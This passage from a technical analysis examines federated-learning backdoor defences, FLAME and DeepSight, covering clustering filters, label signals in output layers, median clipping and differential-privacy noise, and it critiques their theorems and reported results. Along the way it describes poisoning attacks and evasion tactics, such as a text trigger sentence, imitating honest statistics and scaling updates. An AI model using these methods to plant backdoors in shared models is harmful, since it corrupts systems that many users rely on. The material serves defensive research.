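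The small example shows why the majority rule still works when there is a decoy at 120 degrees. The decoy brings the total to eight updates, which raises the minimum cluster size from four to five. The server links the five honest updates, at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 degrees, before it reaches any longer link, then stops and rejects all three malicious updates. Because of the decoy, the server now needs the honest update at 14 degrees to make up the majority, so it accepts that update too.

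A majority rule should also work regardless of how many backdoors the attacker uses, because it does not rely on putting the malicious updates in a group of their own. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on network traffic with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. They divided the malicious clients evenly among one, two, four or eight backdoors, each based on a different type of attack by the Mirai malware. In every case, the attack success rate was 0%, 95.2% of the removed updates were malicious, and all the accepted updates were benign. The filter therefore stopped every malicious update by itself, before clipping and noise were applied.

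The FLAME paper also reports these figures for a run with no backdoors, but the removal precision cannot be right, because with no malicious clients every removed update is honest and the precision is zero. In another test, each of the 40 malicious clients trained on four backdoors at once, and FLAME again kept the attack success rate at zero.

Splitting up the attackers was unlikely to defeat this filter, because 40 clients are too few to form a majority however they are divided. The 60 honest clients had a good chance of forming one because they all monitored network traffic from smart-home devices, which tend to behave alike, and only 51 of them had to link up before a malicious update joined the group.

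## Label signals in the output layer: how DeepSight decides

FLAME removes updates that fall outside the majority group, so it rejects those from honest clients with unusual data along with the attackers'. In the dissertation *IoT Security*, which covers both defences, Nguyen (2024) presents DeepSight as a way to make FLAME's clustering more accurate when clients' data differ. DeepSight still clusters the updates, but it chooses which ones to reject by estimating how varied each client's training labels were.

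DeepSight relies on a backdoor being a much simpler task than the one the model is meant to learn. One text backdoor, for example, makes the model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from astoria tastes". If half of a malicious client's training data serves this backdoor, half of its labels come from that five-word sentence, even though the vocabulary has 50,000 words. An honest user's posts contain a far wider mix of words. The server never receives the labels, but training leaves traces of them in the network's last layer.

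### Why a label moves its output neuron

The output layer has one neuron for each class. Neuron i receives the activations a = (a₁, …, a_H) from the layer before and computes a score, wᵢ · a + bᵢ, from its weights and bias. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. Training on an example of class c tries to reduce the loss −log p_c. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, derive how this loss changes with each score: the derivative is p_c − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so one training step with learning rate η changes the biases by

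Δb_c = η(1 − p_c) for the correct class

Δbᵢ = −η pᵢ for every other class

and changes each neuron's weights by Δbᵢ times the activations a. The correct class's neuron therefore moves one way and all the others move the opposite way. It also moves furthest, because 1 − p_c is the sum of all the other probabilities. If a model with four classes gives each a probability of 0.25, the correct class's bias rises by 0.75η and the other three each fall by 0.25η.

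Zhao and colleagues used this difference in sign to read the label from the gradient of a single training example. They recovered the label every time on three image datasets, one with 5,749 classes. The method requires a separate gradient for each example, but a federated client submits the combined result of many steps on many examples.

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, work out what remains visible in the combined update. Suppose a client takes one step on a batch of B examples, of which Nⱼ belong to class j. Let Sₙ,ⱼ be the average probability that the model gives to the wrong class j when the right answer is n. The expected change in class j's bias is

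E[Δbⱼ] = (η/B) · (Nⱼ · Σₙ Sⱼ,ₙ − Σₙ Nₙ · Sₙ,ⱼ)

where both sums run over all classes n other than j. Examples of class j push its bias up, and examples of other classes push it down. Each push depends on how wrong the model still is, so the update reflects frequency multiplied by error. A hundred examples that the model already classifies with 99% confidence push their class up by about 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit. Ten backdoor examples whose target label still has a probability near zero push that label up by about 10 units.

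This helps DeepSight detect a new backdoor, because the global model gets nearly all the poisoned examples wrong. By the same formula, the signal should fade if the backdoor gets into the global model, since the poisoned examples then cause little further change.

Later work on privacy attacks confirms that updates carry this information. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes how a server could infer a client's label distribution from the uploaded models or updates, and *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes how it could do so from last-layer gradients collected over many rounds. In both, the server has some auxiliary data of its own, as it does in Chen and Vikalo's work. DeepSight's server has none, so it uses a rough measure.

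### Normalised update energies

Rieger and colleagues measure how much training changed each output neuron. They call this the neuron's energy, and define it as the sum of the absolute changes in its bias and its H incoming weights:

Eᵢ = |Δbᵢ| + |Δwᵢ,₁| + … + |Δwᵢ,H|

The normalised update energy, or NEUP, is the neuron's share of the total squared energy over all P classes:

Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / (E₁² + … + E_P²)

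Squaring makes the largest energies stand out. Dividing by the total removes the effect of the update's length, because an attacker who multiplies the update by λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by λ², leaving Cᵢ unchanged. It also stops an attacker from using one client with very large energies to make the other malicious updates look ordinary by comparison.

Taking absolute values loses some information, because a class can have a high energy when its examples are missing as well as when they are common. In an untrained four-class model, the expected change in a class's bias is proportional to its share of the client's data minus 0.25. If a class makes up half of the data, its bias rises by 0.25 units, and if it has no examples, its bias falls by the same amount. Changes in the weights are less predictable, since different inputs produce different activations. The problem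 shrinks as the number of classes grows. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 words, the bias for a word that never appears falls by only 0.00002 units, while the bias for a word that makes up 1% of the labels rises by about 0.01.

NEUPs depend entirely on the output layer, so an attacker might try to train the backdoor without changing that layer. Rieger and colleagues tested this attack on network traffic data, poisoning 90% of the malicious clients' data and training for up to 100,000 passes over it. The training failed to implant the backdoor even in the attacker's local models.

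### Threshold exceedings

To turn the NEUPs into a verdict on a single update, DeepSight counts how many classes have a NEUP that is not negligible next to the largest one, C_max. The cut-off is

ξ = max(0.01, 1/P) · C_max

and the number of classes with Cᵢ > ξ is the update's threshold exceedings. A low count means that a few labels dominated the training. The 1/P term raises the cut-off for models with fewer than 100 classes, where every NEUP might otherwise exceed it.

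A NEUP is a squared energy, so the cut-off is easier to interpret after taking the square root. With 100 or more classes, a class counts if its energy is more than 10% of the largest energy. This threshold rises to about 32% with ten classes and 50% with four.

Suppose a four-class model receives an update with energies (4, 3, 5, 4). The squares add up to 66, so the NEUPs are about 0.24, 0.14, 0.38 and 0.24. The cut-off is a quarter of the largest, or about 0.09, and all four NEUPs exceed it. For an update with energies (10, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the NEUPs are about 0.993 for the first class and 0.002 for each of the others. The cut-off is about 0.25, and only the first NEUP exceeds it.

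The server flags an update as suspicious if its count is low compared with the other clients' counts. The boundary is half the median count over all updates in the round. If the median in the example is four, the boundary is two, so the server flags the update with one exceeding but not the one with four.

The DeepSight paper gives two versions of the rule. In the text, the server flags updates whose count is below the boundary, but in the algorithm listing it also flags those whose count is equal to it. An update with energies (10, 6, 1, 1) has two exceedings, so with a boundary of two it would pass under the text's rule but be flagged under the listing's. The difference hardly matters when counts are in the dozens, but ties are common when there are only a few classes.

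With two classes, neither version can flag any update. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each training example changes the two output neurons by equal and opposite amounts, which makes their energies equal. Under ordinary gradient descent, every update therefore has two exceedings and the boundary is one, whatever labels the clients hold.

Rieger and colleagues also tried threshold factors other than 0.01 on network traffic, with 70 honest and 30 malicious updates. A lower factor raised the counts, especially those of malicious updates, so the server missed more of them. A higher factor reduced the counts of honest updates and caused more false alarms. Above about 0.05, so many honest counts fell that the median dropped too, which lowered the boundary and reduced first the false alarms and then the detections.

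The median also makes the classifier depend on an honest majority. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median cannot fall below the lowest honest count, but many malicious updates with low counts can pull it toward the bottom of the honest range. Honest clients can still be flagged. If the median is 57, the boundary is 28.5, so the classifier flags an honest client with 20 exceedings.

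### Division differences on random inputs

DeepSight's other new measure compares what the local and global models predict. The server has no real data to run them on, so it generates 20,000 random inputs, s₁ to s₂₀₀₀₀. If f(s; W)ᵢ is the probability that model W gives to class i on input s, the division difference, or DDif, of that class is

DDifᵢ = (1/20,000) · Σₘ f(sₘ; W)ᵢ / f(sₘ; G)ᵢ

A value of 1 means that training left the class's probability about the same on average, and a value of 2 means that it doubled. The predictions are meaningless because the inputs are noise, but the ratios are still informative because training a model on many examples of one label slightly raises that label's probability even on unrelated inputs. Clients with similar label mixes should therefore have similar DDifs, and a backdoor's target label should have a high DDif.

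An average of ratios can depend heavily on a few inputs. If the probability of a class rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 on one input, that input adds as much to the sum as 100 inputs on which the probability stayed the same. DeepSight calculates the DDifs three times with different random seeds, which reduces its dependence on any one set of inputs.

Unlike NEUPs, DDifs reflect changes anywhere in the network, because they come from running the whole model. For the same reason, they change when an attacker scales an update. Suppose an update to the output layer multiplies a class's probability by 1.1, before softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Scaling that update by ten would multiply the probability by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Rieger and colleagues state that scaling does not affect DDifs, but the theorem they cite covers only NEUPs.

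### Combining the clusterings

DeepSight uses three kinds of features to group clients with similar data: the cosine distances between output-bias updates, the NEUPs and the DDifs. It runs HDBSCAN once on the cosine distances, once on the NEUPs and once on each of the three sets of DDifs. Here HDBSCAN can find any number of clusters. Rieger and colleagues would rather split honest clients into too many groups than risk grouping honest updates with malicious ones.

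The five results are hard to merge directly because cluster 1 in one run may not correspond to cluster 1 in another. DeepSight therefore converts each result into a table of pairwise distances, with 0 for two updates in the same cluster and 1 for two in different clusters. It averages the three DDif tables into one, then averages that table with the cosine and NEUP tables. The next table gives the combined distance for some possible pairs.

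| Cosine | NEUPs | DDifs (three seeds) | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | Same cluster | Same cluster in all three | 0 |
| Same cluster | Same cluster | Same cluster in two | 1/9 |
| Different | Same cluster | Same cluster in all three | 1/3 |
| Different | Different | Same cluster in one | 8/9 |
| Different | Different | Different in all three | 1 |

DeepSight then runs HDBSCAN a final time on these combined distances to produce the clusters it uses. Each kind of feature contributes at most a third of the distance. If an attacker gets a malicious update into the honest cluster on its DDifs alone, its distance from those honest updates drops only from 1 to 2/3. The honest updates remain closer to one another, as long as the other features still group them together.

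The conversion to zeros and ones discards how close two updates were, so two updates just on either side of a cluster's edge get the same distance as two that are far apart.

### The vote within each cluster

DeepSight then accepts every update in a cluster if fewer than a third of them are flagged, and otherwise rejects them all. Rieger and colleagues set the threshold at a third instead of half because they expect the classifier to miss malicious updates more often than it flags honest ones.

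If the classifier flags 12 of the 30 updates in a cluster, the server discards all 30, including the 18 that looked normal individually. If it flags only five, the server keeps the whole cluster. The vote can therefore catch malicious updates that the classifier missed and keep honest ones that it flagged by mistake. Both corrections depend on the clusters being reasonably pure. In a cluster of nine malicious updates and 21 honest ones, the malicious updates would get through even if the classifier flagged all nine. If it flagged ten malicious updates in a cluster with 20 honest ones, the server would discard the honest updates as well.

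In one test, an attacker controlled 80 of 200 clients and gradually increased the poisoned data rate across them from 5% to 20%, so that the weakly poisoned updates might connect the more heavily poisoned ones to the honest cluster. DeepSight rejected 61 malicious updates and accepted the other 19, which had very low poisoned data rates. It rejected no honest updates, and the attack success rate was 0%.

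DeepSight differs most from FLAME in its vote. Suppose 60 of 100 clients write mostly about sport, 30 write about cooking and 10 are malicious, and each group forms its own cluster. FLAME's majority rule keeps only the sport cluster, so the honest clients who write about cooking lose their influence on the model. DeepSight can keep both honest clusters, because neither has an unusually narrow label mix. It can also accept every update in a round, which makes it better suited to training without an attack.

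In a test without an attack, a randomly initialised model learned slightly more slowly with DeepSight than with no defence, but soon reached a similar accuracy. With Krum, which accepts a single update, accuracy levelled off at about 60%.

### What happens to outliers

HDBSCAN can leave some updates outside every cluster, and the DeepSight paper does not specify what to do with them. It also does not give the minimum cluster size or the other HDBSCAN settings. Anyone who implements the defence has to choose these details, and the choice can undo DeepSight's main advantage over FLAME.

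The algorithm listing starts with an empty set of accepted updates and adds clusters that pass the vote. If outliers belong to no cluster, the server never adds them, in effect rejecting updates for being unusual. Outliers might instead form one cluster, since the hdbscan library gives them all the same label. Code that simply compares labels would then also give any two outliers a distance of 0, however different they were. Or each outlier might be its own cluster, which fits DeepSight's description of clients as belonging to groups with similar data, some with only one member.

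Suppose three of ten outliers are malicious, and the classifier flags exactly those three. Under the literal reading of the listing, the server rejects all ten. If the outliers share a cluster, only 30% of it is flagged, so the server accepts all ten. If each outlier is its own cluster, the server rejects the three malicious updates and keeps the other seven.

The published results count against the literal reading. DeepSight removed no honest updates in the main text test, although the honest clients there differed so much that clustering on DDifs treated them as outliers. A rule that drops all outliers could have kept every honest update only if the final clustering placed every honest client in a cluster. The results do not distinguish between the other two readings.

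### Separate models in the last round

In the last round, the server averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client its own cluster's model. It still clips all the updates.

This step is meant to contain an attack that gets past the earlier ones. If the malicious clients have a cluster to themselves, only they receive the model built from their last updates. The step is also meant to help if the backdoor entered the global model in an earlier round. Honest clients start the last round from that model, but their own training may weaken the backdoor, and the malicious updates no longer counteract this. Rieger and colleagues compare the process to transfer learning, in which a model trained for one purpose gets further training for another. A single round may not be enough to remove a backdoor, and they report no separate test of this step.

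The last round also requires training to have a known end, which a keyboard model that keeps learning from its users may not have. It leaves the server with several models instead of one. A client in a small cluster receives an average over few updates, and an honest client that is put in a malicious cluster receives the backdoored model. In the text test, 100 randomly selected clients take part in each round, and the paper does not explain which of the final models the other clients should get.

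### Results on text and network traffic

The main test of DeepSight used the constrain-and-scale attack on two tasks. For next-word prediction, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, and they began to attack after the model had trained for 5,000 rounds. For network intrusion detection, the clients held traffic from a smart weather station, and 25 of the 100 clients were malicious, with half of their data poisoned. For this task, the attack success rate is the share of malware traffic that the model classifies as normal, and main-task accuracy is the share of normal traffic that it classifies as normal.

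All figures in the table are percentages. "Clipping and noise" is a defence based on differential privacy that limits updates to a fixed maximum length. The model ensemble trains several models on random subsets of clients and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

| Defence | Attack success: text | Attack success: traffic | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 22.4 | 100 |
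| Clipping and noise | 21.9 | 14.8 | 20.6 | 82.3 |
| Model ensemble | 100 | 100 | 22.6 | 93.2 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 100 | 22.5 | 99.2 |
| FLGuard (early FLAME) | 0 | 0 | 21.7 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 0 | 0 | 22.6 | 100 |

DeepSight stopped both backdoors and matched the accuracy of a model trained without an attack. On both tasks, it removed every malicious update and no honest ones, so its removal precision and accepted-benign share were both 100%. FLGuard also stopped both backdoors but lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on text. Rieger and colleagues attribute this loss to the honest clients FLGuard discarded. The noise FLGuard adds to the model may also have contributed.

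The result held for five text backdoors, 12 kinds of traffic from the Mirai malware, and an attack that splits the trigger between groups of malicious clients, which had a 64.5% success rate without a defence. On the weather station data, Rieger and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients up to 45%, the attackers' learning rate, and their number of training passes. They report that DeepSight classified every update correctly.

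Across 24 types of smart-home device, the attack success rate was always 0% and removal precision averaged 99.7%, although the filter sometimes missed malicious updates and on one device removed nothing. Main-task accuracy averaged 96.5%, compared with 97.2% for undefended models under attack. For one brand of smart light bulb, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.7%. Every update that DeepSight removed there was malicious, so discarding honest clients cannot have caused the loss, and the paper does not explain it.

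DeepSight's designers ran these tests themselves, and most of the attacks concentrated on a single simple backdoor, which the label measure is built to find. In *BackDFL* (2026), a later benchmark for training without a central server, DeepSight ranked only in the middle tier of defences.

### What each component catches by itself

Rieger and colleagues also tested the filter's components separately. They turned each clustering into a filter that rejects outliers and used the threshold exceedings as a classifier with no vote. The table gives the percentage of malicious updates that each component caught in a selection of the tests. In every traffic test except the one on the camera with 50% poisoned data, the setting was chosen to be difficult and at least one component struggled.

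| Test | Cosine | DDifs | NEUPs | Exceedings | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station, 10% poisoned data | 100 | 63.3 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |
| Weather station, three backdoors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Weather station, attacker imitates honest DDifs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smart plug, 10% poisoned data | 0 | 100 | 100 | 36.7 | 100 |
| Camera, 10% poisoned data | 16.7 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
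| Camera, 50% poisoned data | 100 | 56.7 | 100 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Clustering on DDifs detected none of the malicious updates on the text task. The honest clients wrote about such different things that their DDifs were scattered, while the malicious clients all trained on the same sentence and had very similar DDifs. The malicious updates therefore formed the tightest group, so the filter treated them as normal and the honest updates as outliers.

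DeepSight can use the same clustering because it does not treat a tight group of updates as honest. It only needs the clustering to group the malicious updates together and keep them apart from the rest. On this task, the exceedings classifier flagged every malicious update, so the vote rejected their cluster.

The attacker imitated honest DDifs by adding a penalty to the training objective for differing from them. Rieger and colleagues made this easier by giving the attacker access to the honest clients' actual models, which their threat model does not allow. The attack worked on the DDifs but failed against the other features.

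For the smart plug, the classifier flagged 36.7% of the malicious updates, which matches 11 of 30. If all 30 formed their own cluster, the flagged share was just over the one-third threshold, so the vote led DeepSight to reject the whole cluster, including the 19 updates the classifier missed. With nine flags instead of 11, DeepSight would have accepted all 30.

Clustering on NEUPs alone caught every malicious update in all 20 listed tests, as did DeepSight, so the case for the full ensemble is weaker than the table suggests. The other features might still help against an attacker who targets the NEUPs, but none of these tests includes such an attacker. The comparison also leaves out the honest updates that each component removed by mistake. An outlier filter could score 100% here while discarding many honest clients, which DeepSight was built to avoid.

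The perfect scores at a 10% poisoned data rate conflict with another result in the same paper. In separate tests on network traffic, DeepSight missed six of 25 malicious updates at rates of 8% and 10%, and all of them at 5%. The percentages in the component tests suggest 30 malicious clients instead of 25, so the set-ups differed, and at such low rates a small change may affect whether a cluster passes the vote. DeepSight had grouped the missed updates with honest ones, and the exceedings classifier had not flagged them. The attack success rate was still 0%, which Rieger and colleagues credit to clipping.

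## Clipping and noise: what they do to the updates that remain

FLAME's filter accepted some malicious updates on CIFAR-10, and DeepSight's accepted all of them when malicious clients used only 5% of their data for the backdoor. Both defences therefore clip the accepted updates to a maximum length, which limits how far each one can move the global model. FLAME also adds random noise to the average.

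### The median length as a limit

The server measures the length of every client's update, eᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁‖. The median of all n lengths becomes the clipping bound for the round, Sₜ. The server then multiplies each accepted update by

min(1, Sₜ / eᵢ)

An update longer than the bound shrinks to exactly Sₜ and keeps its direction. Shorter updates stay as they are.

Suppose five honest updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and two malicious ones have lengths 5 and 12. The clipping bound is the median length, 1.1. If the filter accepts the malicious update of length 5, the server multiplies it by 0.22 to shrink it to 1.1. The honest update of length 1.3 also shrinks to 1.1. The mean length would be a poor bound because it is already about 3.2 and the attacker can raise it at will, whereas stretching the longest update from 12 to 12,000 leaves the median at 1.1.

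If most clients are honest, the median length always lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. At least half of all updates are no longer than the median, and the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, so at least one of those updates is honest. By the same argument, at least one honest update is no shorter than the median.

The attacker can still move the bound within that range. In a round with 60 honest and 40 malicious clients, very long malicious updates push the median up to between the 50th and 51st shortest honest updates. Very short ones pull it down to between the 10th and 11th, so the server clips whichever of the 50 longer honest updates it accepts. This would slow training without planting a backdoor.

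The median includes rejected updates, which protects the bound when the filter makes mistakes. If the filter in the small example accepted both malicious updates and only two honest ones, of lengths 0.8 and 1.0, the median length of those four would be 3.0, but the median of all seven would still be 1.1.

Clipping shrinks honest updates even when nobody attacks, because about half of the updates in any round are longer than the median. Clients whose data differ most from what the model has already learned probably send longer updates, so they probably lose the most influence.

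Clipping limits the attacker's influence in each round. If m of the L accepted updates are malicious, together they can move the average by at most (m/L) · Sₜ, where Sₜ is the clipping bound. Clipping does not change a malicious update whose length is already within that bound.

### Why a fixed limit fails

Earlier defences clipped updates to a fixed maximum length, but honest updates get shorter as training goes on. If honest updates start at a length of about 5 and end at about 0.5, a bound of 1 removes most of each honest update early in training and later allows malicious updates twice as long as honest ones. A bound set to the median update length shrinks along with the honest updates, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

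In tests on network traffic, Nguyen and colleagues compared fixed clipping bounds with a bound set to the median. A fixed bound of 10 was too loose, and the backdoor worked every time once the poisoned data rate reached 35%. A fixed bound of 0.5 reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but main-task accuracy also fell to 0%. The median bound kept the attack success rate at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

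The result for the clipping bound of 0.5 also shows a weakness in how the traffic tests measure success. A model that raises an alarm for all traffic classifies none of it as normal, so its attack success rate and accuracy are both 0%. A low attack success rate on this task is therefore informative only when accuracy stays high.

### FLAME's noise rule

After averaging the clipped updates, FLAME adds a separate random number to every weight in the global model. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

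σ = λ · Sₜ, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for images and text and to 0.01 for network traffic. If the clipping bound is 2, the noise changes a typical weight in the image model by about 0.002. The noise shrinks during training because the clipping bound shrinks.

Under FLAME's published rule, the noise level σ can rise only if λ or the median update length rises, and the filter affects neither in that round. Yet Nguyen and colleagues attribute a small loss of accuracy, in a test with very different clients, to FLAME choosing a higher σ because the filter had missed malicious updates.

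The symbols ε and δ come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and for any set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ R] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. An observer who sees the result therefore learns little about whether that person's record was in the data. The factor grows exponentially with ε and is about 2.7 at ε = 1.

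A common way to achieve this is to add normally distributed noise. The amount depends on the computation's sensitivity, Δ, the largest change that one record can cause in the result. The standard formula for the noise's standard deviation is σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). FLAME uses the same formula with the clipping bound Sₜ in place of Δ.

Theorem 1 of the FLAME paper states that a differentially private model is "backdoor-free" if the server adds noise by this rule. The argument assumes that differential privacy rules out backdoors, that the clipping bound can stand in for sensitivity, and that reasoning about linear models carries over to deep networks.

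### From private to backdoor-free

FLAME treats D₁ as a clean dataset and D₂ as a poisoned one. If training is differentially private, it must produce similar models from both, so the poisoned data cannot have much effect. The paper calls this a new definition of "backdoor-free".

The reasoning works when ε is small and the datasets differ very little. Suppose training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. With ε = 1, adding one poisoned record raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ.

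FLAME's values of ε are far outside this range. The table gives the published settings and the limit each ε places on the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Task | λ | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 0.001 | 3705 | about 10¹⁶⁰⁹ |
| Network traffic | 0.01 | 395 | about 10¹⁷¹ |
| Text (Reddit) | 0.001 | 4191 | about 10¹⁸²⁰ |

Even for network traffic, the inequality allows an outcome with a probability of one in 10¹⁷¹ on clean data to become certain on poisoned data, so it rules out nothing of practical interest.

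The formula also does not hold for such large values of ε. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019), which FLAME builds on, states it only for ε between 0 and 1, and above that range it understates the privacy loss. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and one record shifts the result by Δ, the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability densities with and without that record averages Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.001Δ, that average is 500,000, so the true ε for the image task would be over a hundred times the reported 3705.

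The definition also covers a change to only one record, while a malicious client can change its whole dataset and an attacker can control dozens of clients. Nguyen and colleagues note that the definition extends to several changed records, but their noise formula does not account for how much the guarantee weakens. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate this. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private with respect to one client's entire data, then for k clients ε becomes kε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and ten malicious clients, an outcome can become about 22,000 times as likely, and δ grows about 12,800-fold.

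The theorem by Du and colleagues has the same limitation, and its conclusion is weaker than "backdoor-free". It concerns how much worse a privately trained model does on outliers, such as poisoned examples, than on normal data. A large gap helps the trainer to find the outliers. The guaranteed gap is at most

T − 2(e^(cε) − 1)

where c is the number of outliers in the training data and T is the gap for an ideal model. (The full bound subtracts further terms.) Their losses lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1, and the guarantee disappears once cε reaches about 0.41. With 100 poisoned examples, ε would have to be below about 0.004.

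Differential privacy can support robustness guarantees, but only within explicit limits. Xie and colleagues prove robustness only for a bounded number of malicious clients, and they add up the privacy loss over all training rounds. They also find that more privacy does not always strengthen the guarantee that the model's predictions will stay the same, because too much noise makes the model worse.

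A backdoor also involves a trigger in the input, which private training alone does not cover. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore limits both the number of training records an attacker may add or remove and the size of the change to the test input. The method uses randomness in both training and prediction, calculates the combined privacy loss numerically, and has to sample many models to certify private training. Its experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. FLAME's theorem does not limit the poisoned records or the trigger.

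### Formally private training that kept its backdoor

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested differentially private training against a backdoor in network intrusion detection. They simulated ten clients, up to two of them malicious. The clients used DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step. The table reports macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1.

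| ε | Attack success | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 90% | 0.654 |
| 2.14 | 77% | 0.637 |
| 0.73 | 78% | 0.653 |
| 0.32 | 73% | 0.623 |

Tusar and Sazid conclude that DP-SGD reduces accuracy only slightly but does not mitigate the backdoor. The attack success rate did fall by 17 percentage points from the weakest to the strongest privacy setting, but the table gives no measure of spread, and some of their other results varied widely between random seeds. Even at ε = 0.32, the backdoor worked on nearly three quarters of trigger inputs. This ε is more than 11,000 times smaller than the one FLAME reports for images, so the study is strong evidence against the premise that a differentially private model has no backdoor.

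Tusar and Sazid's experiment is much weaker evidence about FLAME as a whole, which they did not test. In their experiment, each client adds noise during training, and the formal guarantee protects single training examples. FLAME's server adds noise once per round to the averaged model, after filtering and clipping. An attacker who fully controls a client could skip DP-SGD but could not prevent the server from adding noise. The study also used only one small network and one family of triggers.

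Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that client-side noise weakens a backdoor but also hides the statistical traces that filters such as FLAME and DeepSight rely on.

### From sensitivity to the clipping bound

The second premise replaces the sensitivity, which the server cannot measure without the clients' data, with the clipping bound. Nguyen and colleagues start by imagining that each client's model receives its own noise, in proportion to that model's sensitivity Δᵢ. Averaging n noisy models has the same effect as adding noise once to the average, with variance

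σ² = λ² · (1/n²) · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²)

This step is correct if the noise is independent. FLAME then replaces (1/n²) · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) with Sₜ². But if every Δᵢ equals Sₜ, the expression equals Sₜ²/n. For 100 clients, the derivation therefore gives a standard deviation a tenth as large as the one FLAME uses. The extra noise does not weaken the defence, but the approximation does not follow from the steps before it.

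A more serious problem is that both the filter and the bound depend on the updates. In the standard method that Xie and colleagues describe, the server clips every update to a fixed length S and adds up the results. One client can then change the sum by at most S, so the server can set the amount of noise based on S. In FLAME, one changed update can also alter the median, which changes the amount of noise, and can affect which other updates the filter accepts. For example, FLAME accepts all 100 updates from two separate groups of 50 clients, but if one client switches groups, it can accept 51 and reject 49. FLAME's privacy proof does not account for these effects, as it would need to.

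### From linear models to deep networks

Theorem 2 of the FLAME paper states that backdoored models have high sensitivity if they are very long or point in a very different direction from honest ones. If so, filtering and clipping would reduce the amount of noise needed. The proof considers a linear model, whose output for an input x is

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity is high because the output changes with the length of the weight vector w and with the angle θ between w and an input. But the filter measures a different angle, the one between two clients' updates. Also, the paper defines sensitivity by how much the result changes when one record changes, but no record changes in the proof.

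Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no such proof exists for deep networks, so they ran an experiment. On network traffic, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, they added different amounts of noise under three conditions. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, in percent.

| σ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
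| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor only when it was strong enough to cut accuracy almost in half, but with the filter, the smallest amount of noise tested was enough to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for Theorem 2.

The filter alone could also explain the results. In another test with 40 malicious clients on the same kind of data, it rejected every malicious update by itself. If it did the same here, there was no backdoor left for the noise to remove. The experiment has no condition with zero noise, so it cannot show that any noise was necessary after filtering.

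Clipping raised accuracy from 80.5% to 100% at the lowest noise level. The paper does not explain why unclipped updates did so much worse after filtering. The perfect accuracy in the first row with noise alone may be misleading, since a model that classifies all traffic as normal would score 100% on both measures.

### How much noise the backdoor meets

The noise is both large and small, depending on how one measures it. FLAME's CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million weights. If each receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.001Sₜ, the whole noise vector has a length of about

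√2,700,000 × 0.001Sₜ ≈ 1.6Sₜ

This is longer than the average of the clipped updates, which is at most Sₜ long. The same calculation gives about 4.5Sₜ for the Reddit model and 7.1Sₜ for the traffic model.

But that length is spread over millions of directions. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001Sₜ along any single direction fixed in advance, including the one towards the backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, 86.2% of the updates that FLAME accepted were benign, so 13.8% were malicious. An attacker can give all of these malicious updates the maximum length and point them in the same direction, which moves the average by 0.138Sₜ. That is 138 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, so the noise has practically no chance of cancelling it. Raising the standard deviation to match the shift would take 138 times as much noise, with a total length of about 227Sₜ, which would very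 likely ruin the model.

Adding noise over many rounds does not improve protection against malicious updates that keep pointing the same way, because they accumulate faster than the noise unless honest training counteracts them. After 100 rounds with the same clipping bound, their total is 100 times that of one round, while the noise's standard deviation along one direction is only ten times as large because independent noise partly cancels out.

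The honest clients' shared progress survives the noise for the same reason. Adding equal noise in every direction cannot by itself affect the backdoor selectively, so any selective effect must come from how the network responds to the noise.

### What the noise may still do

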